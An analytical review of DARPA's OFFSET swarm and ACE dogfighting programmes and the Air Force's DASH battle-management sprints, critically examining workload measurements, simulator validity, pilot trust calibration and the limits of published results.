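From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested how well one person can command a swarm of robots. Nobody can approve every move of a hundred robots, so software has to choose the vehicles and plan their routes without a person's approval. The programme aimed to give small infantry units swarms of air and ground robots for missions in towns. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) gives the final goal as 250 robots working across eight city blocks for four to six hours.

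Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete swarm system (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) presents Northrop Grumman's system, which also had a single operator. The Raytheon BBN team recorded its commanders' workload in the field, and Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person can.

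### The swarm and its controls

The Raytheon BBN team's robots were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team had planned to bring 250 to the last exercise but had 183, made up of 139 multirotor drones and 44 ground vehicles. Low prices made a large swarm affordable, but the robots' sensors and processors were too weak for them to detect and dodge one another quickly. Outdoors they relied on GPS positions that could be off by five metres, which is many times the width of a drone.

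The commander works in a room out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding a controller in each hand. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the display as a sand table, a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander can turn, enlarge and look into. Robots appear on it as small symbols, and pointing at one shows its battery level, radio link, current task and planned route.

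The commander gives orders as tactics, a narrower version of the plays in IMPACT. To survey a building, the commander clicks on it and confirms. A program called the dispatcher then looks for five free drones with enough battery, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone plans its own route, flies there, searches and returns to its takeoff point. Missions usually begin with a plan the team wrote beforehand, which can launch dozens of robots at one signal. The commander then fills gaps and reacts to what the robots find.

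The team also built a simulator on AirSim, a program from Microsoft Research. They used it to develop the software, rehearse mission plans and study how to launch a large swarm from a small area. During real missions, it supplied virtual robots that appeared on the sand table beside the real ones. The commander could give both kinds the same order, and the dispatcher could assign either kind to carry it out. The commander could tell that a robot was virtual only by the dashed grey box around its symbol.

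Adding virtual robots let the team test the interface with a larger swarm than the team owned, and keep working when wind grounded the real drones. It also made the main reported numbers harder to interpret.

### Printed tags for enemies

The towns were army training sites with real buildings, but printed markers called AprilTags stood in for the people. An AprilTag is a square black-and-white pattern, similar to a simple QR code, that a cheap camera can read. DARPA's staff fixed the tags to walls, roofs and boxes, and each represented something such as an entrance, a civilian, an enemy fighter, a bomb or a piece of intelligence. When a drone read a tag, software looked up the tag's number and showed the matching symbol on the commander's display. Chung counts 811 different tags at the 2020 exercise. Staff there could also change the scenario by showing tags on electronic-paper screens.

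Bluetooth signals represented attacks. A robot that came within range of an enemy's transmitter counted as knocked out and had to abandon its task until another transmitter, called a "medic", revived it. Robots could knock out enemies in the same way, but some enemies had to be attacked by several robots with the right equipment at the same moment.

At the final exercise, the tags knocked out so many robots so early that the team added a mobile medic, a person who walked among the landed drones with a Bluetooth device. Walls and reflections changed the signals' range unpredictably, so an enemy could knock out a robot at a distance that the sand table showed as safe.

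Tags made recognition far easier than it would be in war. A correctly read tag immediately shows whether it represents a civilian or a fighter, whereas software that looks at people will make mistakes and report doubtful cases. Adams and colleagues accept that such errors could increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the radio network had little spare capacity. The commanders therefore didn't have to decide from a poor picture whether someone was a threat, which is one of the hardest jobs in a real town. The printed enemies also couldn't move to a better position or work out where the drones were landing.

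### Estimating workload from the body

The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site with 43 buildings. Adams and colleagues collected workload data in 12 shifts. Eight were outdoors. The other four took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day and used only virtual robots. Two commanders mostly took turns.

About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate several kinds of workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. Sensors covered the time in between. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks converted the readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The headset left no room for an eye-tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from an existing model of a different task and used its average value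 throughout. They combined the parts as follows, where 70.4 is the highest total in that model:

overall workload = 100 × (measured parts + model averages for missing parts) / 70.4

An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and one of 25 or less as underload. The software produced 12,181 usable estimates, one every five seconds. Of these, 377 (3.1%, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours) were overload and none were underload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

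The percentage is less exact than it looks. The researchers had trained the networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The estimates of visual workload could not rise when there was more to watch, though watching was probably a large part of the job in virtual reality. The noise meter kept failing, and even in the five shifts where it worked for a time, only 22% of its readings were good. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings, and they used noise to estimate both mental and listening workload.

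These faults could hide overload, but stress could also make the estimates show overload that was not there. At 10:43 on 16 November, one commander's physical workload was estimated at 63, although the commander was moving far too little to justify that figure. Adams and colleagues attributed this to stress and fatigue, which raise heart and breathing rates. The inflated figure helped push the overall estimate just above 60.

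The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 on a 100-point scale and the estimates averaged 47, but there was no independent measure to show which was more accurate. The estimated changes within a shift are more believable than the estimated level, because the estimates tended to rise when the commander was visibly busy creating orders or dealing with a fault.

### What overloaded the commanders

The largest swarms did not produce the most overload, which suggests that the number of robots did not determine workload. The table lists seven of the 12 shifts and the number of robots available or planned for each, which is higher than the number moving at any one time.

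| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Real robots | Virtual robots | Estimates classed as overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | B | 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | A and B together (A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

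The highest rate came from a shift run in a hotel room with 26 virtual robots. That shift had no speech recordings, so its estimates depend more on the model than most of the others do. Outdoors, commander B averaged about seven points more than commander A. The table covers too few shifts, and only two people, to show how workload changes with swarm size, but it doesn't support the idea that size is the main cause.

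On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the team planned to launch every real robot at once. More than half of the shift's overload estimates fell in the 35 minutes when the visitors were there. During that time, Commander B was freeing blocked drones, sending out more, and trying to work out whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out. B had rated stress at the maximum shortly before the start.

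The longest unbroken overload of the exercise occurred on 17 November and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No real swarm was in the air at the time, but the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 virtual robots.

Afterwards, commander A described feeling "red lined" when choosing vehicles one at a time because A could not trust the dispatcher's choices. This was partly because the dispatcher would mix real and virtual drones in one task, which left safety staff near the launch area unsure how many drones to expect in the air. Once, A was told to launch only virtual drones from an area that also held real ones, and a wrong click could have endangered the crew.

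The commander had to sort real robots from virtual ones only because the swarm mixed the two, so live-virtual missions can overstate the commander's workload. They can also understate it, because the virtual robots always carried out their orders and never blocked a real one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Where the simulator matched the town

The team was unusually careful in checking one of its simulator's predictions, about congestion, against field results. A drone that can't find a clear path hovers while it looks for another, using up a battery that lasts only 10 to 20 minutes. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) calculated that 240 robots would not fit into the planned launch area at safe distances, so they used the simulator to look for better ways to launch.

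In each of 1,600 simulated missions, 60 drones set out to survey 12 buildings in a model of one of two training towns. Spacing the drones four or five metres apart generally reduced the total time they spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves usually also helped, but six waves sometimes made matters worse. The number of times drones were blocked was a poor measure of congestion. In the tightest layouts it could be low because drones stayed stuck over the launch area and never got far enough to meet a second obstacle.

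After the exercise, Brown and Adams took the mission plan from 16 November, removed its virtual robots and ground vehicles, and ran it 20 times in the simulator. They compared the first hour with the live records. The simulator produced an average of 38 blocks at the start of the mission, with a standard deviation of about 9, compared with 31 for the real drones. New blocks per minute followed a similar pattern in both, with a correlation of 0.82.

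The correlation for how long blocks lasted was 0.996, but most blocks in both sets were very short, and one dominant group is enough to produce a high correlation. The real drones had 195 blocks of under 30 seconds, close to the simulator's average of 203. They also had 46 blocks that lasted between 30 seconds and a minute, while the simulator averaged only 17.

Some of the differences have known causes. The simulator had no enemies, so simulated drones crowded around one building that was heavily defended in the real exercise, where drones were knocked out before they could queue there. The simulator also left out the orders the commander gave during the mission and treated all drones as the same model. Its batteries drained at a steady rate and lasted an average of 22 minutes for one type of drone and 30 for another, longer than the real flights.

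Brown and Adams conclude that the simulator is good enough for comparing launch plans. This is reasonable because a planner mainly needs to know which of two layouts causes less trouble. The evidence comes from only one live shift, since the others were unsuitable for reasons such as high winds and records that mixed in the Northrop Grumman team's vehicles. More live shifts would strengthen it, as would testing two layouts outdoors to see whether the one that did better in simulation also did better there.

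The simulator helped much less with reliability. Buildings and trees cut robots off from the radio mast, and whenever the network needed a restart, the team had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle too. On 17 November, when gusts reached 28 miles per hour, drones of the oldest type began crashing almost immediately after launch. The next day, the commanders ordered five drones to attack a fortified target together, but only one took off.

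Silent faults were the biggest obstacle to commanding the swarm as a single unit. A drone could look available but fail to respond, and the dispatcher would choose it again for the next task. The commander, who remembered which drones had failed, started picking vehicles by hand. Walker and colleagues report that the commander often ended up controlling vehicles individually later in a mission. They had developed the interface mostly with simulated robots and assumed that the automation for high-level orders would work. They advise other designers to build the controls for single vehicles first and add swarm-level orders as the automation matures.

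### A hundred robots and one human

The claim that one person can command a hundred robots in real-world missions depends on what counts as commanding and which robots are counted. On 16 November, the best-documented shift, the team set out 91 real robots. Commander B launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, though not all at the same time. Adding virtual robots brought the total to 103. Walker and colleagues give a maximum of 226 robots under one commander, which must include virtual robots because the real fleet had 183. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, a 2024 summary for the public, gives a figure of up to 250 at once and doesn't mention virtual robots.

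Seventy-four real robots in one shift is still far more than the six live vehicles the IMPACT operator had in Australia or the three in the British army trial of 2025. The swarm's robots were simpler and flew short missions, but they flew in a built-up area with power lines and bad radio reception.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. The results therefore show what experts can do. An infantry soldier with a week's training might do much worse, particularly at guessing which drones have silently failed.

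Other people helped the commander by changing the batteries, reviving drones, watching for danger and running the dispatcher. Another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use, such as which building to survey next, so the commander turned decisions into orders and dealt with the results but did not make all of the decisions. A small infantry unit would have to find people for these other jobs or automate them. Chung lists launching, recharging and recovering swarms among the problems left for later work. At the final exercise, one company showed a container designed to do this for up to 80 drones.

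The missions also had no enemy that adapted to the swarm and, as far as the published accounts show, no jamming, both of which would matter in a war. The network failed repeatedly even without jamming, and commander A recalled giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." An enemy who caused such failures on purpose would be attacking the system at its weakest point, and the commander's workload would probably rise just as the robots stopped responding.

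Success is also hard to judge, because neither account gives a mission score. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions. Walker and colleagues write that the swarm surveyed every building included in the exercise and found various threats, but they claim only that it generally achieved at least some of the objectives in each mission. The exercise provides good evidence that one expert, with a prepared plan and a support team, can launch and redirect dozens of cheap robots in a mock town, but little evidence about how much of a battle that person could win.

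A single commander may not be the best arrangement. On the last afternoon, both commanders ran the swarm together and divided their part of the town between them. Commander A found the work easier and was not overloaded. Commander B found it harder because of the extra talking and because it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused what, but the researchers did not measure B's workload during that shift. The team tried this only once, and the network failed during that shift too.

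More recent results suggest a much lower limit if the operator has to keep track of individual drones. In *FleetScape*, six professional drone pilots used a mixed-reality sand table to supervise simulated fleets of up to 15 drones that inspected buildings. As the fleets grew, the pilots answered questions that tested their situation awareness. They could supervise five to ten drones and still know what was going on. With more, they began to wait for alerts and react to them.

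The OFFSET researchers did not test their commanders' situation awareness in this way. Commander B's longest overload on 16 November came while B was trying to find out how many robots were still active and how many had been knocked out, even though tactics were supposed to make it unnecessary to follow each drone. A commander can't check a hundred robots one by one, so the software has to report these numbers.

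## Air Combat Evolution: from simulated dogfights to trust in a real cockpit

In OFFSET, a commander who wrongly trusted a drone might lose a machine worth a few thousand dollars. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA began in 2019, puts the person inside the aircraft that the agent flies. The agent is supposed to handle the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other, while the pilot manages the wider battle. The agent must fly well, and the pilot must trust it as much as it deserves. ACE worked on the agent's flying and the pilot's trust mostly in separate stages.

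| Stage | Aircraft | At the controls | The human pilot's job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Simulated F-16s | An agent in one, a human in the other | Fight the agent |
| L-29 flights at the University of Iowa | Real jet trainers | Nominally an agent | Do another task and keep an eye on the agent |
| X-62A flights, from December 2022 | A real, modified F-16 | A working agent | Run the test and guard safety |

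### Five wins in a simulator

In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator their team built at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Its core was JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. The simulator ran faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more battles than any pilot. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each entered an agent.

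The leading agents used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. The laboratory's own best agent learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. Whenever it won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the pool of opponents, so the opponents improved as the agent did. This training fits an agent closely to the simulator's rules, including any that differ from real combat.

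Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, set out those rules. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a two-degree cone extending from the opponent's nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

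A second of steady aim did one unit of damage at 500 feet and half a unit at 1,750 feet. At 1,000 feet the cone was about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. An agent therefore gained most by getting very close and pointing its nose precisely. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

In the final on 20 August 2020, an agent named Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Banger had more than 2,000 flight hours in the F-16 and was a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights, mostly with quick gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out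 of the plane of the fight.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the five straight wins over Banger. Five fights against one pilot is a small sample, and an agent that won only 55% of its fights against Banger would still have a 5% chance of winning five in a row. But Lockheed Martin's agent, which lost to Falco 16–4 in the final between agents, also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. A more useful question is how far the conditions favoured software.

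The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise, and the agent could adjust its controls 50 times a second. A pilot in a real fight has to find the opponent, keep it in sight and estimate how fast it is closing. The laboratory tried to offset the agent's advantage by giving Banger a virtual-reality headset that showed range, closing speed, health bars and an enlarged outline of the enemy. This gave Banger more information than a pilot normally has, but Banger still had to read it and then move a stick, while Falco received it as numbers.

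DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information about the aircraft was unrealistic. That assumption matters a great deal for a tactic that depends on aim. At 1,000 feet, a 20-foot error in the opponent's reported position would leave the opponent outside the cone of an agent that aimed perfectly at the reported spot.

The trials also tested skill at flying and shooting, but not teamwork. Banger was the agent's opponent, so the two never divided a task, exchanged information or handed over control. DeMay and colleagues suggest that such victories can help build people's confidence in automated partners. They might, but a pilot who has watched an agent win with perfect information could easily trust it too much when its information is poor.

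### A real jet and a pretend agent

To study trust, ACE used L-29s, two-seat jet trainers owned by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes many flights by Air Force test pilots, with cockpit sensors to record the pilots' physical responses.

Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, explains that the basic method is to divide the pilot's attention. The pilot gets a mission commander's task to work on during a partly automated dogfight, while a helmet-mounted tracker follows their eyes. A pilot who trusts the agent should be able to work on the task, while one who doesn't will keep looking up to see what the aircraft is doing.

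Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, looked for signs of pilots' trust in an autonomous agent during flight, with nine pilots and nine short combat episodes. They measured how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much of their visual attention went to checking it, and how hard they were working mentally, then compared these measures with conventional trust questionnaires.

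How often a pilot looks up to check the agent is an ambiguous sign of trust, as it was for the army aviators who watched the machine less when they had chosen to hand over a task. A pilot who rarely checks may have judged the agent correctly or may be complacent. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to separate appropriate trust from too much or too little. Danger also complicates the measure. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) examined whether factors such as the distance between the aircraft drive the pilot's workload. If they do, a pilot may look up because the enemy is close, whatever they think of the agent.

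In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) went on to test whether a system for calibrating pilots' attention could improve how they divide it. A real aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agent's control of it was simulated. During the manoeuvres, participants worked on non-flying tasks from the combat scenario, with and without the system. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust went up and workload went down.

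Most experiments in this field put a real or scripted agent into a simulated vehicle. In this arrangement, the pilot instead felt real acceleration and had a real reason to look outside, so the measurements of gaze and workload are more believable than those taken at a desk. It also let researchers study trust before anyone had an agent that could safely control a jet.

If a person flew the manoeuvres on the agent's behalf, participants experienced the habits of a human pilot, who normally avoids frightening the people on board. This is a familiar weakness of the Wizard of Oz method, since a learned agent may turn more abruptly or approach another aircraft faster than any instructor would. Participants who knew that a competent human could step in would also have less reason to watch closely.

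### Whether trust should go up

Attention calibration aims to have the pilot watch the agent enough to step in when something goes wrong, while leaving time for the battle. A related project at SoarTech, one of the eight AlphaDogfight competitors, addressed how a system can keep a pilot's trust at the right level. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) divides the job into measuring the pilot's trust during the fight, measuring how trustworthy the agent is at that moment, and changing the display when the two don't match.

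SoarTech's display, tested in virtual reality, had three cues. One showed whether the aircraft was attacking, defending or neither, another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the third warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the attack-or-defence indicator useful. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and a wrong figure would be worse than none. The turn warning did not fully work in the evaluation, but Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where an unexpected turn presses the pilot into the seat.

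Taylor also gives a definition of miscalibrated trust, taken from a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada, that shows why a higher trust score can be bad news. It compares the agent's real chance of success with the pilot's own chance and with the pilot's estimate of the agent:

over-trust: estimate of the agent > pilot's own chance > agent's real chance

under-trust: agent's real chance > pilot's own chance > estimate of the agent

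Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights from a certain position and estimates that the agent would win 50%, so the pilot takes over. A new display raises that estimate to 70%, and the pilot now leaves the agent in control. If the agent wins 80% of the time, the display has corrected under-trust. If it wins 40%, the pilot was right to take over before, and the display has created over-trust. A trust questionnaire would show the same increase in both cases.

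The definition covers only decisions, so it leaves out errors of judgement that don't change them. A pilot who would win 60% of fights is right to let an agent that wins 80% fly, even if the pilot expects it to win 95%. This optimism becomes dangerous only when the agent's chances drop below the pilot's own, perhaps because of a broken sensor, and the pilot doesn't notice.

The three improvements Smith and Schnell reported could all come from pilots dividing their attention better, or from pilots no longer checking on the agent. Pilots who stopped checking would have less to do, perform better on their other tasks and probably report more trust, until the agent made a serious mistake. Average scores on these measures can't show which explanation is right.

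A good test would include episodes where the agent flies badly, just as the IMPACT experiments included bad plans. If the system works, trust should fall in those episodes. Taylor makes the same point about displays, which must sometimes lower the user's trust.

### An agent at the controls

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew it over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Ryan Hefron, the officer who managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones first but skipped that stage to save a year or more.

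Nine months after those first flights, the agents faced a human pilot in another F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

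*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, gives the clearest example of a difference between simulator and aircraft. Early in the flights, test pilots complained that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed based on its distance from the target. The engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

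The live safety rules also differed from those of the 2020 AlphaDogfight competition. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. In AlphaDogfight the minimum altitude was 1,000 feet, and the simulated gun did the most damage at 500 feet, half the live minimum separation. An agent that flew as it had in the competition would have tried to get closer to the other aircraft than the live rules allowed.

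In the first flights, Hefron told Popular Science (*Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*), the pilot in front ran the tests while the pilot behind monitored the surroundings and guarded the aircraft's safety. A person can't reliably notice and correct a mistake in one second, so the aircraft also had automatic protection. The Air Current describes a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called this "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

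Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. This is a good result, but it reflects the agent, the limits and the pilots together. Kohler doesn't mention how often the automatic system disconnected the agent, which would be a better measure of the agent alone.

Twenty-one flights are also too few to show that failures are rare. Even if all 21 had been dogfights without an intervention, the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as 13% of flights. Javorsek makes a related point about self-driving cars, which by one estimate would need to drive 275 million miles to show that they are at least as trustworthy as human drivers. The Air Force had only one X-62A with which to accumulate flights.

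Officials would not say how many of the dogfights the agents won, citing national security. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports Hefron's argument that the question misses much of what the team tested. His argument is fair if the purpose was to find out whether a learned agent can fly safely near another aircraft, but the win rate is also the most direct evidence of how well combat skill transfers from simulation.

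Before its agents flew, Shield AI required them to win more than 90% of the fights in which they were attacking and lose fewer than 10% of those in which they were defending. Live results from the same starting positions could be compared with these thresholds. A live win rate of 88% when attacking would suggest that the simulator was a good guide to tactics, while 50% would suggest that it had greatly overstated the agents' ability. However, the public has only the judgement of Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, that the agents "performed well in general".

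*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet. The ride showed official confidence in the agent but added little evidence to support it. A month earlier, Valpiani had pointed out that no procedure yet existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

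### Real sensors and later flights

The dogfights still left out much of the difficulty of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or contested environments. The agents therefore still had some of the unrealistically good information they had in 2020.

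Tests in April 2026 began to change this. An infrared sensor under the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet and sent its data to an agent, which steered the aircraft into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The company does not state how many the agent attempted or how hard the T-38 tried to escape. An intercept is also less demanding than a dogfight, because the agent only has to reach a good position, not hold a precise aim on a turning opponent. Still, the agent used a real sensor, so perfect information can't explain this success.

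Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of tests that month, which put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tried stricter rules to keep agents within limits set by their users.

In *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), Lockheed Martin makes a stronger claim, that a missile-evading agent's skill transferred robustly from simulation to flight. The company reports billions of simulated missions followed by more than 100 test points in the X-62A. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the announcement leaves unclear whether the team trained the agent once and then flew it, or alternated between training and flight.

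If an agent succeeds in the air on its first attempt, its simulator was accurate in the ways that mattered. If engineers correct the agent after every flight, its eventual success is stronger evidence of how quickly they can repair it than of the simulator's accuracy. Lockheed Martin mentions updates between flights that took only hours, so at least some of the success probably came from those repairs. Quick repair is valuable in a test programme, but a squadron at war might meet a new missile before anyone has time to retrain the agent.

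By July 2026, agents were also flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit under the VENOM programme. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and agent control, which is the simplest form of adaptable autonomy. DARPA (2026) plans to use these aircraft in ACE's successor, AI Reinforcements, for fights beyond visual range involving several agents.

### Flying skill and teamwork

Basic flying skill has carried over from simulation to real jets. Learned agents have flown an F-16 through hard manoeuvres close to another aircraft, and more recently have used a real sensor to intercept one. They needed corrections along the way, as well as limits that the first simulator did not have. We don't know how much of its combat advantage Falco would keep in a real jet, because the win rates from live fights are secret and no published live fight has matched the conditions of the 2020 simulated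 dogfights.

There is much less evidence on teamwork. DARPA held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year, but the public accounts of the X-62A flights contain no measurements of trust. In April 2024 Hefron still described cooperation between a human and an agent in a dogfight as a future milestone. Valpiani, who later moved to DARPA, said in July 2026 that many hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of combat agents.

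The X-62A's safety record can't fill this gap because its pilots were there to watch the agent and the aircraft, whereas an ACE pilot is supposed to look away and manage the battle. If a safety pilot never needs the switch, that is reassuring about the agent, but it is little evidence of whether a busy pilot would notice in time that the switch was needed. The L-29 pilots were busy with the right kind of task, but the agent they had to judge was not really flying the aircraft.

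The obvious next experiment would combine the two. A pilot in the front of the X-62A would work on the battle while a learned agent flew, with a safety pilot behind. In some episodes the agent would make a harmless mistake, such as drifting towards an altitude floor set far above the ground, and researchers would measure how soon the pilot noticed. The same pilots would fly the same episodes in a simulator. Patrick Highland, who led the study of nine pilots, took over AI Reinforcements in 2026 and would be well placed to run the experiment. The result would matter even more for uncrewed wingmen, because a pilot cannot feel another aircraft begin to turn the wrong way. An F-22 pilot has directed one such wingman, the FQ-44, in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

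## DASH and MASH: AI planning tools in a simulated command centre

The agents in ACE fly one aircraft at a time. The US Air Force is also testing AI tools for battle managers, who direct many aircraft at once from a command centre or a radar plane. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software developers and battle managers spend two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The developers write planning tools, and the battle managers try them in simulated battles. In the third sprint, in September 2025, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, chained several tools together.

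The Air Force has reported its results mainly in press releases and interviews with officers, which give striking numbers but few details of the methods behind them.

### What a course of action is

The sprints follow the Transformational Model, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each of the first three sprints covered one of those 13. DASH 1 dealt with what a crew is able and allowed to do about something it has detected, such as striking it, jamming it or leaving it alone. DASH 2 dealt with choosing the best weapon system for a target. DASH 3 dealt with building a course of action, which adds the route, the timing and all the supporting aircraft.

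Suppose a crew must destroy a command bunker at 02:00 with a bomber that flies at 450 knots. The direct route is 1,500 nautical miles and takes 3 hours 20 minutes, so the bomber must leave at 22:40. It will be within range of an enemy missile site from 01:30 to 01:50, and another aircraft must jam the site's radar during those 20 minutes. A southern route of 1,950 nautical miles avoids the missiles. It takes 4 hours 20 minutes, plus 20 minutes to refuel from a tanker aircraft, so the bomber must leave at 21:20.

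Each route, with its supporting aircraft and timings, is one course of action, and each can fail in a different way. If the jamming lasts from 01:25 to 01:55 and the bomber leaves ten minutes late, the bomber will spend five minutes within reach of the missiles after the jamming stops. If the tanker already has another mission, the southern plan is impossible.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, used the example of a bomber with several possible approaches to explain why machines suit this work. Three bombers, four routes, three tankers and five departure times give 180 combinations, and a computer can work through all of them in less time than a crew needs to discuss two.

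### Five experiments

| Event | Task | Battle managers | Main published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about an object | US and Canadian | Crews with tools decided seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | US | Tools answered in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a course of action | US, Canadian and British | Under a minute against about 19 minutes; 97% viable against 48% |
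| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | One officer's crew did five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with trade-offs | US Air Force and Space Force | No figures for speed or accuracy |

Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built the tools for DASH 1. Six companies and one Air Force team built those used from DASH 2 to MASH.

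*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the basic design. To set a baseline, the battle managers first fought a simulated battle with only their usual tools and training. At the end of the sprint, they fought a similar but not identical battle with the new software. Besides the gain in speed, the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone, and its errors were "on par with human error".

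Changing the battle prevents crews from reusing remembered answers. But the tools always come last, after two weeks of practising and discussing this one kind of decision, so the comparison has the same weakness as STAR-SKY's fixed order of flights. Practice could explain part of the seven-fold gain in DASH 1, which was for people and software together, though it can't explain how a computer answers in eight seconds. A second crew that fought both battles without the tools would show how much of the gain came from practice.

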